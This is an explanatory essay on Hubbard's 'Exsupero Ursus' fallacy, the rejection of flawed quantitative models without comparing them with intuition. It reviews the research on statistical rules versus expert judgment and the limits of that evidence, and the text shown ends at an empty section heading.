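# Hubbard's Exsupero Ursus fallacy: rejecting imperfect models that still beat intuition

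## What the fallacy is and where the name comes from

The Exsupero Ursus fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a method because it has a flaw and then defaulting to another method whose flaws and track record nobody has checked. People mostly commit it against quantitative models, which are explicit procedures for turning stated inputs into a number or a probability. One example is a spreadsheet that multiplies the chance of a data breach by its likely cost. People usually fall back on unaided judgment, or intuition, which means estimating in their heads with no fixed procedure.

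The name comes from Douglas Hubbard, an American management consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything* (2007) and *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009). Hubbard urges managers to put probabilities on risks they would rather rate by feel. His firm, Hubbard Decision Research, sells that kind of analysis, so he has heard the objections to it many times and has an interest in rebutting them.

The "ursus" is a bear from an old joke. Two hikers are about to enter the woods, and one is wearing running shoes instead of boots because he has heard there are bears. His friend points out that nobody can outrun a bear. "I don't have to outrun a bear," says the first hiker. "I just have to outrun you." For Hubbard, the bear stands for perfect accuracy, which no method reaches, and the friend stands for whatever method people would use instead.

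The joke is much older than the name, which Hubbard and Seiersen (2016) introduced in chapter 5 of *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, a long reply to security professionals who object to measuring risk with probabilities. They admitted that they had "just made up" the term with Google Translate, and offered "beat the bear" as an alternative. The Latin is ungrammatical, since the bear is the object of the verb and "ursus" should be "ursum". The remark about Google Translate suggests that the name was new in 2016 and doesn't appear in Hubbard's earlier books. Hubbard (2020) used the bear again in the second edition of *The Failure of Risk Management*, in the title of chapter 9, *Bears, Swans and Other Obstacles to Improved Risk Management*. He explained there that he wants a quantitative risk assessment to improve on managers' unaided intuition.

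### The error as an inference

Written out as an argument, the fallacy is short:

- The model has error. Therefore, use judgment.

This is invalid, because the premise tells us nothing about judgment. It could be true while judgment has ten times as much error. Compare:

- The model has more error than judgment. Therefore, use judgment.

This argument is valid, at least for someone who has to use either the model or intuition and wants the smaller error. It depends entirely on comparing the two, which people leave out.

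Someone who reasons in the first way may still choose the better method by luck, but their reasoning is faulty. Hubbard and Seiersen define the fallacy for decision-making methods of any kind, so "experts make mistakes, therefore use my model" is as bad an argument as the one they complain about.

Their main example is an operational risk officer who challenged quantitative methods by asking how anyone could model all the factors. Nobody can, and modelers don't try to. But the officer's own judgment and the scoring methods he preferred also left out many factors. He had compared the model with an imaginary method that misses nothing, rather than with the methods he went back to using.

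Hubbard and Seiersen suggest answering this sort of objection by asking how the person's current method fixes the shortcoming. In the keynote *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, Hubbard (2024) listed the usual complaints: there isn't enough data, each situation is unique, the subject is too complex to model, and you can't know that you have all the variables. He thinks people silently add to each complaint the conclusion that they are better off relying on experience. Every complaint might be true, but a shortage of data and complexity are also problems for someone estimating in their head.

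The question does more work on a concrete case. One security professional told Hubbard and Seiersen that an unpatched server could lead to so many different outcomes that the honest estimate of the loss was somewhere between $0 and $500 million, and asked what use it would be to tell a board that. Their reply was to ask what a risk matrix would do with the same server. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and the analyst places each risk in a cell marked low, medium or high. The analyst would probably have put this server in a single cell, even though the range ran across most or all of the impact columns. The uncertainty would be exactly as large as before, and the board would no longer see it. (They also doubted that every loss in that range was equally likely, in which case the analyst knew more than the bare range let on.)

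### "You are already using a model"

The test question rests on a premise that Hubbard often repeats, that a person who decides in their head is already using a model. They select some facts, weigh them somehow and arrive at an estimate. Hubbard and Seiersen quote Christopher "Kip" Bohn, an actuary at the insurance broker Aon, who tells people who insist that a risk can't be modelled, "We just want the model out of your head." Hubbard gives the same reply to several of the objections in *The Savage and Hubbard Top Ten List of Lame Excuses*. They were collected by Sam Savage, who has campaigned alongside Hubbard for putting numbers on uncertainty. Savage found that the two of them had been hearing the same excuses for years and answering with the same jokes. The bear appears at number two on the list, under the excuse "My quantitative model might not be right."

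Calling intuition a model stretches the word a bit. An intuitive judgment has no written inputs, nobody else can inspect it, and it may change from one day to the next. Hubbard reports that his firm measured this inconsistency using over 30,000 probability estimates from analysts, including more than 2,000 pairs in which the same scenario came up twice. For cyber risks, he says, inconsistency explained 21% of the variation in the experts' answers, and the information they had been given explained the rest.

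The premise that judgment is also a model is enough to support Hubbard's point that judgment shouldn't be accepted by default when a written model fails. It can't show that the written model is better, because a person may know something relevant that the spreadsheet leaves out.

The statistician George Box famously said that all models are wrong but some are useful. People quote him for reassurance, and also as a reason not to take any particular model too seriously. Hubbard and Seiersen add that some models are *measurably* more useful than others, meaning they predict observed results better and are more likely to lead to the outcomes people want. The addition matters because Box's line alone doesn't help anyone choose a model. If every model is wrong, including the one in your head, pointing out that a model is wrong doesn't narrow the options.

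### How common it is

For the 2016 book, Hubbard and Seiersen surveyed 171 cybersecurity specialists recruited from professional societies and LinkedIn groups. Several questions concerned ordinal scales, such as 1 to 5 or low to high, which give an order but no amounts. Of those who answered, 18% agreed that ordinal scales must be used because probabilistic methods are not possible in cybersecurity. Twenty-three percent agreed that probabilities need exact data and the field doesn't have it, and 29% agreed that ordinal scales or qualitative methods alleviate the problems with quantitative ones.

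Hubbard and Seiersen bring the fallacy into their replies to all of these, which is too quick. Someone who believes that probabilistic methods are *impossible* in cybersecurity thinks only one method is available, so they have nothing to compare it with. Their logic is fine, but they are wrong about the facts. Hubbard and Seiersen reply that real organisations have used every method in the book. The 23% have mostly misunderstood what probabilities are for, since people use them when they lack exact data. They commit the fallacy only if they go on to assume that a 1-to-5 scale handles the missing data better. The 29% do make a claim about the alternative, so Hubbard and Seiersen can fairly ask them how a rating of "medium" would correct an error in a probability.

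About 86% of this group answered more of the attitude questions in favour of quantitative methods than against, and only 8.3% did the reverse. Yet 61% said they used risk matrices. The respondents were volunteers, so these figures are not precise estimates for the profession.

The survey also included a ten-question statistics quiz, and people who scored above the median were more likely to favour quantitative methods. Hubbard and Seiersen conclude that blanket objections are "stats-phobia", caused by not knowing statistics. They may be right about many objectors. But the median score was 3 out of 10, and random guessing would get about 2.3, so the quiz mostly separated people who knew a little from people who knew nothing. An objector's quiz score also isn't evidence about which method predicts better.

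### A worked example

The Brier score is a common way to compare two methods that forecast probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong.

Suppose a model and an expert each forecast the same ten yes/no events, such as whether each of ten projects will finish on time. The model puts 70% on the correct outcome nine times and 10% on it once. The expert is bolder, putting 90% on the correct outcome seven times and 10% on it three times. The last row of the table is a baseline, a very simple rival forecast that gives every event a 50% chance.

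| Forecaster | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.162 |
| Expert | 7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | 10 × 0.5² = 2.50 | 0.25 |

The model's one miss accounts for half of its total error, and it came on the only forecast where the model gave any outcome a probability as high as 90%. The expert made three misses of exactly that size, and replacing the model with the expert would raise the average error from 0.162 to 0.25. Even so, everybody in a meeting would remember the model's miss, and someone would propose going back to the expert.

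Flaws still count under this approach. If the model had a second miss as bad as the first, it would score 0.234 and still be narrowly ahead of the expert. A third would raise its score to 0.306, making the expert the better choice. The choice depends on how the model's total error compares with the expert's.

The expert also does no better than the baseline, which required no expertise whatsoever. This is a bit surprising, given that the expert leaned the right way seven times out of ten. Overconfidence is what ruined the score: if the expert had put 70% on the same ten picks instead of 90%, the result would have been 0.21. The joke has no third hiker, but a fair test should have one, because two methods can race each other closely while both lose to a coin. (Ten events are far too few to rank two real forecasters. The numbers here only show how the arithmetic works.)

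### The nirvana fallacy

The Exsupero Ursus fallacy is related to an older, better-known error. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised economists for the "nirvana approach", in which they compare an existing institution with an ideal one, find a gap and declare the existing one inefficient. The risk officer also did this when he faulted the model for missing some factors, but he committed the Exsupero Ursus fallacy by then choosing a particular rival and never holding it to the same standard.

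Demsetz's remedy was to compare real arrangements with each other. As Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) explains, that means accepting that every real option has flaws. Demsetz did not object to using an ideal as a benchmark, provided that the analyst measures all the practical options against it. The Brier score, for example, has an ideal value of zero, which no forecaster reaches, but it is useful because it shows how far each forecaster is from that ideal.

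### What the charge requires

Hubbard can show that the risk officer committed the fallacy just by showing that the officer never compared the model with intuition. But to show that the officer should use the model, Hubbard needs evidence that it does better than intuition, and the joke doesn't provide any. The model has to beat intuition just as the hiker in running shoes has to be faster than his friend.

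Hubbard and Seiersen accept this burden. They say they recommend their methods because specific research, much of it following the psychologist Paul Meehl's work on experts and statistical rules, found that such methods do better than expert intuition. To settle the question, they ask for a large set of cases, chosen without bias, in which someone has counted the failures of both methods. They refuse to trade anecdotes about famous failures of quantitative methods or about failures of intuition. A defender of a quantitative model without such evidence can still say that the critic's argument is invalid, but has not yet given the critic a reason to switch.

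## The evidence that fixed rules match or beat expert judgment

The research that Hubbard and Seiersen rely on goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked whether an expert or a fixed rule predicts better when both get the same information about a person and only a few outcomes are possible. They might predict, for example, whether a prisoner will break parole or whether an applicant will struggle at law school. Meehl called a prediction clinical when an expert in any field combines the information informally. A mechanical prediction uses a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

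Meehl had come to psychology through the Freudian school, so he was not opposed to clinical intuition. He found about 20 studies that compared fixed rules with expert judgment, and he kept collecting them throughout his career. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the rules seldom did worse than the experts and often did much better.

### Burgess's parole study

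The earliest of these studies came from Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. He chose 21 factors, such as a man's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, then scored each one 0 or 1 and added up the scores. The total predicted reoffending very well at the extremes. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

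In 1928 Burgess compared the rule's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. Each psychiatrist classed the men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. The rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten factors in his favour.

| Forecaster | Right about men judged unlikely to violate | Right about men judged likely to violate |
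|---|---|---|
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% |
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The rule's lead is small because it roughly equals the better psychiatrist in each column, but neither psychiatrist matched it in both. The psychiatrists could also mark a man as uncertain, while the rule had to classify everyone.

The rule was poor in absolute terms, since about half of the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole. A board member could have rejected it for that reason alone and gone back to relying on psychiatrists, who were wrong at least as often.

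### Wins, ties and losses

Recht reports the results of two later reviews that pooled comparisons of fixed rules with expert judgment. Grove and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 comparisons. The rule was clearly better in 46%, meaning more accurate by at least about five percentage points. The two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) gathered 48 comparisons. The statistical method did better in 52%, equally well in 38% and worse in 10%.

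So ties are about as common as wins, and saying that rules beat experts overstates the result. Grove's team more carefully reported "general superiority (or at least material equivalence)", as quoted in Hogarth's *On ignoring scientific evidence* (2006). They found this in medicine, mental health and education, whether the judges were inexperienced or seasoned.

The ties do little to justify choosing the expert by default, though. Someone who knew only that their problem resembled the ones in Grove's collection, and who picked the expert, would do clearly better about one time in 17 and clearly worse almost half the time, often by a wide margin. When the two methods tie, the cheaper one is the better choice, and that is usually the fixed rule.

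Hubbard likes to show audiences Meehl's 1986 verdict that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". The verdict is fair about the direction, but it omits how often the difference in accuracy between rules and experts was close to zero.

### Complaints about the contest

The book outraged clinicians. The psychologist Robert Holt, Meehl's most persistent critic, argued in 1958 that the comparison was unfair because the statisticians could try a rule on a fresh group of cases before relying on it, while the clinicians had to predict without a trial run. This is a reasonable complaint about the early studies, and an expert with practice and quick feedback might well have done better. But as Hogarth notes, the next half-century of studies mostly reinforced Meehl's result.

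A rule can use a clinician's subtle impressions if the clinician records them as ratings. For example, one rule for predicting whether electroshock therapy will work uses the clinician's rating of the patient's insight into their own condition. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, therefore call it bogus to complain that experts have to compete without such impressions because rules can only use numbers.

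Hillel Einhorn had tested that division of labour in 1972 with physicians who were experts in a form of cancer. They looked at biopsy slides, rated several signs of disease and then judged the overall severity. A statistical model that combined their ratings predicted patients' survival time better than their overall judgments did. The model still needed the physicians, since nobody else could read the slides.

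Experts also know about exceptions that a rule doesn't cover. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. But Bishop and Trout report that experts who are free to override a rule find far more exceptions than there are, and end up predicting worse than if they had followed the rule. Extra information can also make predictions worse. Admissions and hiring officers, for example, predict less accurately when they hold unstructured interviews.

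### Why crude rules do well

Fixed rules do well partly because they are consistent. Hubbard's analysts gave noticeably different answers when the same scenario came up twice, whereas a rule gives the same answer each time. One of his methods replaces an expert with a formula fitted to the expert's own past answers, which keeps the expert's views about what matters but removes the inconsistency. His slides list eight kinds of problem in which this method reduced errors, from battlefield fuel to the recovery of cancer patients.

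The other part is more surprising. Most of these rules are linear, meaning that they multiply each piece of information (a cue) by a weight and add up the results:

prediction = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

The obvious way to set the weights is to fit them to past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called the result a proper linear model, and called a model improper if its weights were set any other way. The simplest improper model puts all the cues on the same scale and gives them equal weight. Burgess did roughly this with his ones and zeros. Dawes gathered evidence that simple linear models outdid experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting how graduate students would do.

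The reason is that in many human problems the weights hardly matter, as long as each has the right sign. Statisticians call this the flat maximum principle. Bishop and Trout say it holds when even the best rule isn't very reliable and the cues partly overlap.

Weighting cues equally can lose little accuracy even when the cues don't overlap. In an invented example, four unrelated cues on the same scale have ideal weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. A score with those weights correlates 0.42 with the outcome and explains 18% of its variance. Adding up the four cues without weights gives a score that correlates 0.40 and explains 16%.

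In practice, nobody knows the ideal weights, so a forecaster has to estimate them from past cases. With *n* cases, estimating each weight adds an error of roughly 0.82/*n*, where 0.82 is the share of variance that even the ideal score leaves unexplained. Equal weights require one estimate, for the overall scale, instead of four. That reduces the error by about 3 × 0.82/*n*, or 2.46/*n*, which is more than 0.02 when *n* is below about 120. A firm with records of 60 past projects would therefore predict better with equal weights than with fitted ones.

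In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for rules applied in a new hospital, period or population. Under simplifying assumptions, a linear rule has less error in the new setting than a flexible one if the curved part of the old pattern is less than half as strong there.

This evidence supports simple rules in particular. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared 22 statistical methods on 111 business and economic series, and found that a simple one, which smooths past values after adjusting for the season, would have served a forecaster best overall. Someone who defends an elaborate model by citing Meehl is relying on results that came from much simpler models.

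### Experts against very simple rivals

Parole boards and clinics see similar cases repeatedly, but Hubbard also cites evidence from less regular subjects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked about 82,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics, economics and war over 20 years. He found no domain in which people clearly beat crude extrapolation.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed five studies in which 640 professionals had forecast the results of experiments in their own field, and compared their forecasts with those of simple models. Three of the studies concerned nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The model for those was that nudges have no effect. For an experiment on effort, the model was that people respond only to how much they are paid. For a project that repeated published psychology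 studies, the model was that every original finding was false, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a repeat succeeding by luck.

| What the professionals forecast | Forecasters | Their error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of nudges on gym visits | 90 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Effect of text messages on flu vaccination | 24 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Effect of nudges in 14 trials picked at random from 126 | 237 | 54.59 | 7.48 |
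| Effort at a key-pressing task | 213 | 49,884 | 49,865 |
| Whether psychology studies would replicate | 76 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The errors are average squared errors, and the units change from row to row. The professionals expected the average gym nudge to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. In the last row the errors are Brier scores, and the psychologists' 0.31 is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

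The simple rule "nothing works" was a better forecast of the nudges' effects than the specialists' beliefs, even though it was false, since the text messages raised vaccination by about two people in a hundred. The simple rule about psychology findings was also false, because some of them replicated.

Bowen chose the rival rules after the results were in, an advantage the specialists didn't have. "No effect" may look wise only because these nudges turned out to be weak. The flu figure is also shaky, since it comes from 24 people and a few wild guesses can make up most of a squared error. The gym result is much harder to explain away, because the professionals overestimated the effect of all 53 nudges.

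### Why people drop the better rule

It is odd that people are so quick to give up rules that do this well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university lab played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, some watched the model make 15, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then had to stake a cash bonus on either their own next ten forecasts or the model's.

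The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's forecasts about the business students had 15–29% more error than the model's, and when they ranked US states by airline passengers, they had 90–97% more. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing how the model performed made them less willing to bet on it.

Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human make forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Those 741 people were still among the least likely to choose the model. Even people who had seen the model do better bet on it less than people who had never seen it forecast, although in one of the four experiments that made this comparison, the gap could have been due to chance.

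Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though their errors were larger than the model's.

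Participants who watched only the model and then rejected it committed the Exsupero Ursus fallacy most clearly, because they had seen the model's errors but not those of the forecaster they chose instead. Those who watched both and still chose themselves had less excuse, since they could compare the two. Vanity can't fully explain the effect, which persisted when participants chose between the model and a stranger.

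These were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, but professionals do similar things. Hogarth describes a university admissions director who spent an enormous amount of time reading files. A faculty committee suggested using a statistical model to admit the top 10% of applicants and reject the bottom 10%. The director took it badly, partly because he could no longer claim to read every file. Banks, by contrast, use scoring formulas with a few variables to decide who gets credit, and Hogarth suspects the difference is that banks have money at stake.

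Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, reported "algorithm appreciation", with people preferring advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. This is partly consistent with the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had not yet seen the model make a mistake also trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings and got a roughly even split. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. So Hubbard can't assume that people who reject a model dislike models in general, because often they have simply seen one fail.

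### The NASA missions

Parole scores and admissions formulas are very different from Monte Carlo simulation, which is most of what Hubbard sells. In a simulation, the analyst states a range for each uncertain input. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to show how likely each total is.

Hubbard's best-known evidence that this works in practice comes from NASA. In the second edition of *How to Measure Anything* (2010), he wrote that NASA had applied both a soft "risk score" and Monte Carlo simulations to more than 100 unmanned missions. On average, the simulated estimates of cost and schedule had less than half the error of "traditional accounting estimates". Hubbard gave no error figure for the risk score, so the comparison doesn't show that simulations beat it or NASA's standard 5 by 5 risk matrix. His source for the NASA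 results is his own earlier book.

In his 2024 keynote, Hubbard cited a published NASA study under the heading of Monte Carlo. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) measured how far ten missions outgrew their early plans. By launch, the average spacecraft was 43% heavier than its designers had estimated at the start of preliminary design. Development had taken 36% longer and cost 76% more, even after counting the reserves in the original budget. These results show that early plans were optimistic, but the study did not test whether a simulation forecasts better than a matrix.

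One mission in it does show how a probabilistic cost model performed. STEREO, a pair of spacecraft for observing the Sun, had an early project estimate of $299 million and cost $551 million. Independent estimators ran their cost model on both the 1997 concept and the design that flew. The two ranges of likely cost were so far apart that their curves never crossed. The model was accurate for the finished design, but that design did not exist in 1997.

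The study also includes a regression line, fitted to past missions, that predicts cost from a spacecraft's complexity. The ten missions' original budgets differed from that line by an average of 63%, and their final costs by 22%. This hints that the line would have given more accurate budgets than the project teams did. But the comparison isn't fair, because the 22% figure uses complexity at launch, which was usually higher than when the budgets were set.

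Hubbard's other evidence for Monte Carlo is a study of oil companies in the UK North Sea, which found that firms with more sophisticated decision analysis tended to do better financially. That could be because the analysis helped, or because successful firms can afford more analysts.

Hubbard has a stronger case against the risk matrix itself. His slides cite a 2008 paper by the risk analyst L. A. Cox, who showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. But this doesn't establish how much better Monte Carlo would do, especially with inputs as optimistic as STEREO's.

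For that problem, Freaner and colleagues suggest using the growth of past missions to set an upper bound on the inputs. Under this rule, which is about as crude as Burgess's ones and zeros, an estimator raises the engineers' mass figure by a percentage taken from past missions, however sure the engineers are that this spacecraft is different. *Optimism in early conceptual designs* (Bitten, Freaner and Emmons, 2010) later extended the work to twenty missions.

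## When a flaw is a good reason to reject a model

Someone can accept all of Meehl's evidence and still refuse to apply it to a particular model. The evidence comes mostly from repeated predictions about similar people, with recorded outcomes. Hubbard also defends models of events that are rare, slow to be discovered or entirely new.

### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that rules beat experts almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Suppose a parole board has files on 100 men, and the files are identical. A forecaster who uses only the files has to give all 100 the same probability, *p*, of violating parole. If *q* is the share who go on to violate it, the average Brier score is:

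q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, q(1 − q). The other term is zero only when p = q, so the best forecast for the group is the share who will violate parole. Nobody knows that share in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the rate among earlier men with the same file is a good estimate. An actuarial table lists these rates for every kind of file. Another method that uses the same files can do better on average only by estimating the rates better.

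An expert can beat the table by noticing something that isn't in the file. Say 30 of the 100 men will violate parole. The table gives everyone 30% and scores 0.21. Half the men seem reliable to a psychiatrist, who gives them 10% and the others 50%. If the two halves really do violate at those rates, the psychiatrist scores 0.17. If the impression is worthless and both halves violate at 30%, the same forecasts score 0.25, which is worse than the table's 0.21.

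The professor's broken leg is a case where the impression is obviously right. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but he wanted their exceptions scored too. When a clinician says that a patient is different, someone should check how often the clinician's past claims of this kind were right. Meehl advised ignoring the clinician if that record was worse than the table's.

The argument only works when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, there are many scored cases, and the future resembles the past. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that rules become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they stop working well within years. A critic who points out that a rule is 20 years old has therefore found a serious flaw.

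Commenting on Savage's list of excuses, Hubbard remarks that people who say their situation is unique then rely on their experience, with no sense of irony. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made the same point about medicine in 1952: if every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn from earlier patients either. This is a good reply to the expert, but it doesn't show that the model works. Recht says that if outcomes are completely unlike anything in the past, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them.

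### Fitted rules and guessed inputs

Researchers fitted most of Meehl's rules to recorded outcomes, or at least checked them against those outcomes. Many risk models have not been fitted or checked this way. For example, an analyst asks experts for the chance of a data breach and a range for the loss, and a computer combines their answers. Evidence that parole scores match or beat psychiatrists doesn't automatically apply to such a model.

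*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the closest evidence in Hubbard's favour, a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

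A model can beat an expert even when its weights come entirely from that expert's opinions. But Goldberg's inputs were measured test scores. In a breach model, experts also guess the inputs, and a formula can't correct an input that someone guessed once and got badly wrong.

The usual objection is "garbage in, garbage out". Hubbard replies that a model should be judged by how much garbage it adds or removes compared with other models, including intuition. He also tries to improve the inputs, starting with calibration. An expert is calibrated if, for example, their 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. *Why risk analysis fails* (Samuelson, 2011) reports that Hubbard surveyed 60 firms that used quantitative models and found that most of their experts were far from calibrated. Training and feedback helped a great deal, particularly when the experts had to bet real money on their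 ranges.

Calibrated experts state their uncertainty accurately, which is valuable, but they may still know little about what they are forecasting. Someone who gives every firm the industry's average breach rate could be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell a careful firm from a careless one. Feedback also depends on knowing what happened, which security forecasters may not learn for years. According to an article from INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research, proven insider attacks are rare, take a long time to investigate and often stay partly secret until the prosecution ends.

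Hubbard's other remedy is decomposition. He and Seiersen advise analysts to break a vague estimate into parts they can observe, and to update the parts as data arrive. This can help because errors in the parts partly cancel. Suppose a loss is the product of three quantities, and an expert's guess at each is typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3, so decomposition is worthwhile if a direct guess at the loss would be off by more than that. But if the same optimism affects all three guesses, the errors multiply to a factor of eight. The early plans for NASA's spacecraft had this problem, since the estimates of mass, schedule and cost were all too low.

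Both remedies are sensible, and Goldberg's result makes it plausible that a model built on guesses will often beat the people who made them. But this evidence is much weaker than the evidence for parole scores. To get comparable evidence, someone would have to score the models and the experts on the same events.

The economists Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, also find that psychologists have mostly tested yes/no predictions, which reveal little about the accuracy of probabilities. If a forecaster says "yes" whenever an event seems more likely than not, a "yes" could mean 51% or 99%. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always meant 51% and one who always meant 99% would be right equally often, but their Brier scores would be 0.246 and 0.294.

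This matters when a decision depends on a small probability. One American guideline recommends more than routine breast cancer screening for women whose risk over the next five years is at least 1.7%. A woman with a 1% risk and a woman with a 3% risk will both probably stay free of cancer, so "no" is the best yes/no prediction for each. A study of such predictions can't tell us whether doctors or a risk calculator would do better at deciding which of them needs the extra screening. (Bowen's comparison of replication forecasts avoids this problem because it scored probabilities.)

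### When intuition earns trust

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly run experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using some signs not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A hospital would be wrong to overrule such a nurse with a checklist written for adults.

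Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this kind of skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure about each candidate.

Experts can also be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing fraud. A security officer who recognises a fake email at a glance has probably seen thousands of them, but that experience doesn't help much in estimating the cost of a breach the firm has never had.

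Calling a subject too irregular to predict is not enough reason to reject a model in favor of intuition, because intuition also does badly on irregular subjects. Kahneman and Klein found that rules significantly outperform people when the cues are weak, because rules are more consistent. But they also listed demanding requirements for building such a rule, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing conditions will make the rule obsolete. For a disaster that has never happened, there may be no good basis for trusting either a model or an expert.

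### Numbers that people believe because they are numbers

Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, thinks that many models do harm by looking scientific. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, Stark (2022) coined "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number and then concluding that it must mean something because it is a number. One of his examples is a report on climate change that predicted crime in each US county up to 2099, using more than 200,000 hours of computer time. Stark points out that even perfect knowledge of future temperatures wouldn't be enough to predict next year's crime rate.

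He makes the same complaint about Monte Carlo simulation, which is awkward for Hubbard. A simulation calculates what follows from the ranges the analyst enters, so running it more times can't show whether those ranges are right. Hubbard can accept this and still recommend simulation, because people can't combine ranges correctly in their heads. But simulation improves only the arithmetic and adds no new evidence about the risk.

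Hubbard and Stark disagree more deeply about whether an expert's probability measures anything. Stark compares giving such a probability to estimating an object's weight by thinking hard about it and then treating the estimate as equal to a reading from a scale. Hubbard's calibration tests are a fair response when outcomes become known, because they compare the expert's probabilities with what happened. Otherwise the tests can't be run, and Stark's criticism stands.

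Intuition has false authority too, as Kahneman's time in the army shows, but a number is easier to pass on than a hunch. Once "$4.2 million" is in a budget, the board may never learn that somebody guessed half the inputs. If people act more boldly on a model than on a hunch, the same error can do more damage when it comes from the model, so a fair comparison has to include what people do with the forecasts. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose faith in a model when they see it make mistakes. A model of rare disasters seldom makes a visible mistake, so people can go on trusting it for years.

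### Disasters as evidence

Critics of quantitative models often cite the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The analysts did make bad mistakes. Fukushima's designers ignored important historical precedents, and BP underestimated the risks of its well. According to Samuelson, credit-scoring models treated heavy use of available credit as a sign of overspending. That worked until the housing market fell and squeezed people who had been using credit as a reserve for small businesses, and the models suddenly rated a large part of the population as high-risk.

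In other cases, managers ignored models that were right. William Kahn, who ran risk modelling at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, said its chief executive trusted market prices over the model until the company was $50 billion "underwater" in its pricing of mortgage risk.

A list of disasters leaves out the times when models worked and the times when intuition failed, so only a large comparison of the two could show which fails less. Hubbard has argued from disasters too. According to *An Evening with Doug Hubbard*, an account of a talk in San Francisco, the first edition of *The Failure of Risk Management* used the Challenger disaster and the 2008 crisis, which has also been cited against models, to show that scoring methods are flawed.

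Even a large comparison can mislead if it covers only years without a crash. Suppose a lending model saves a bank $1 million in each normal year compared with its loan officers, but costs it an extra $50 million in a crash that comes once every 25 years. A ten-year study would probably miss the crash and clearly favor the model, although the bank would lose $26 million over 25 years by using it. The danger grows if every bank uses the same model, because they will all make the same mistake at once. Critics who cite 2008 are right that comparisons should include crash years.

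### Options besides the model and the expert

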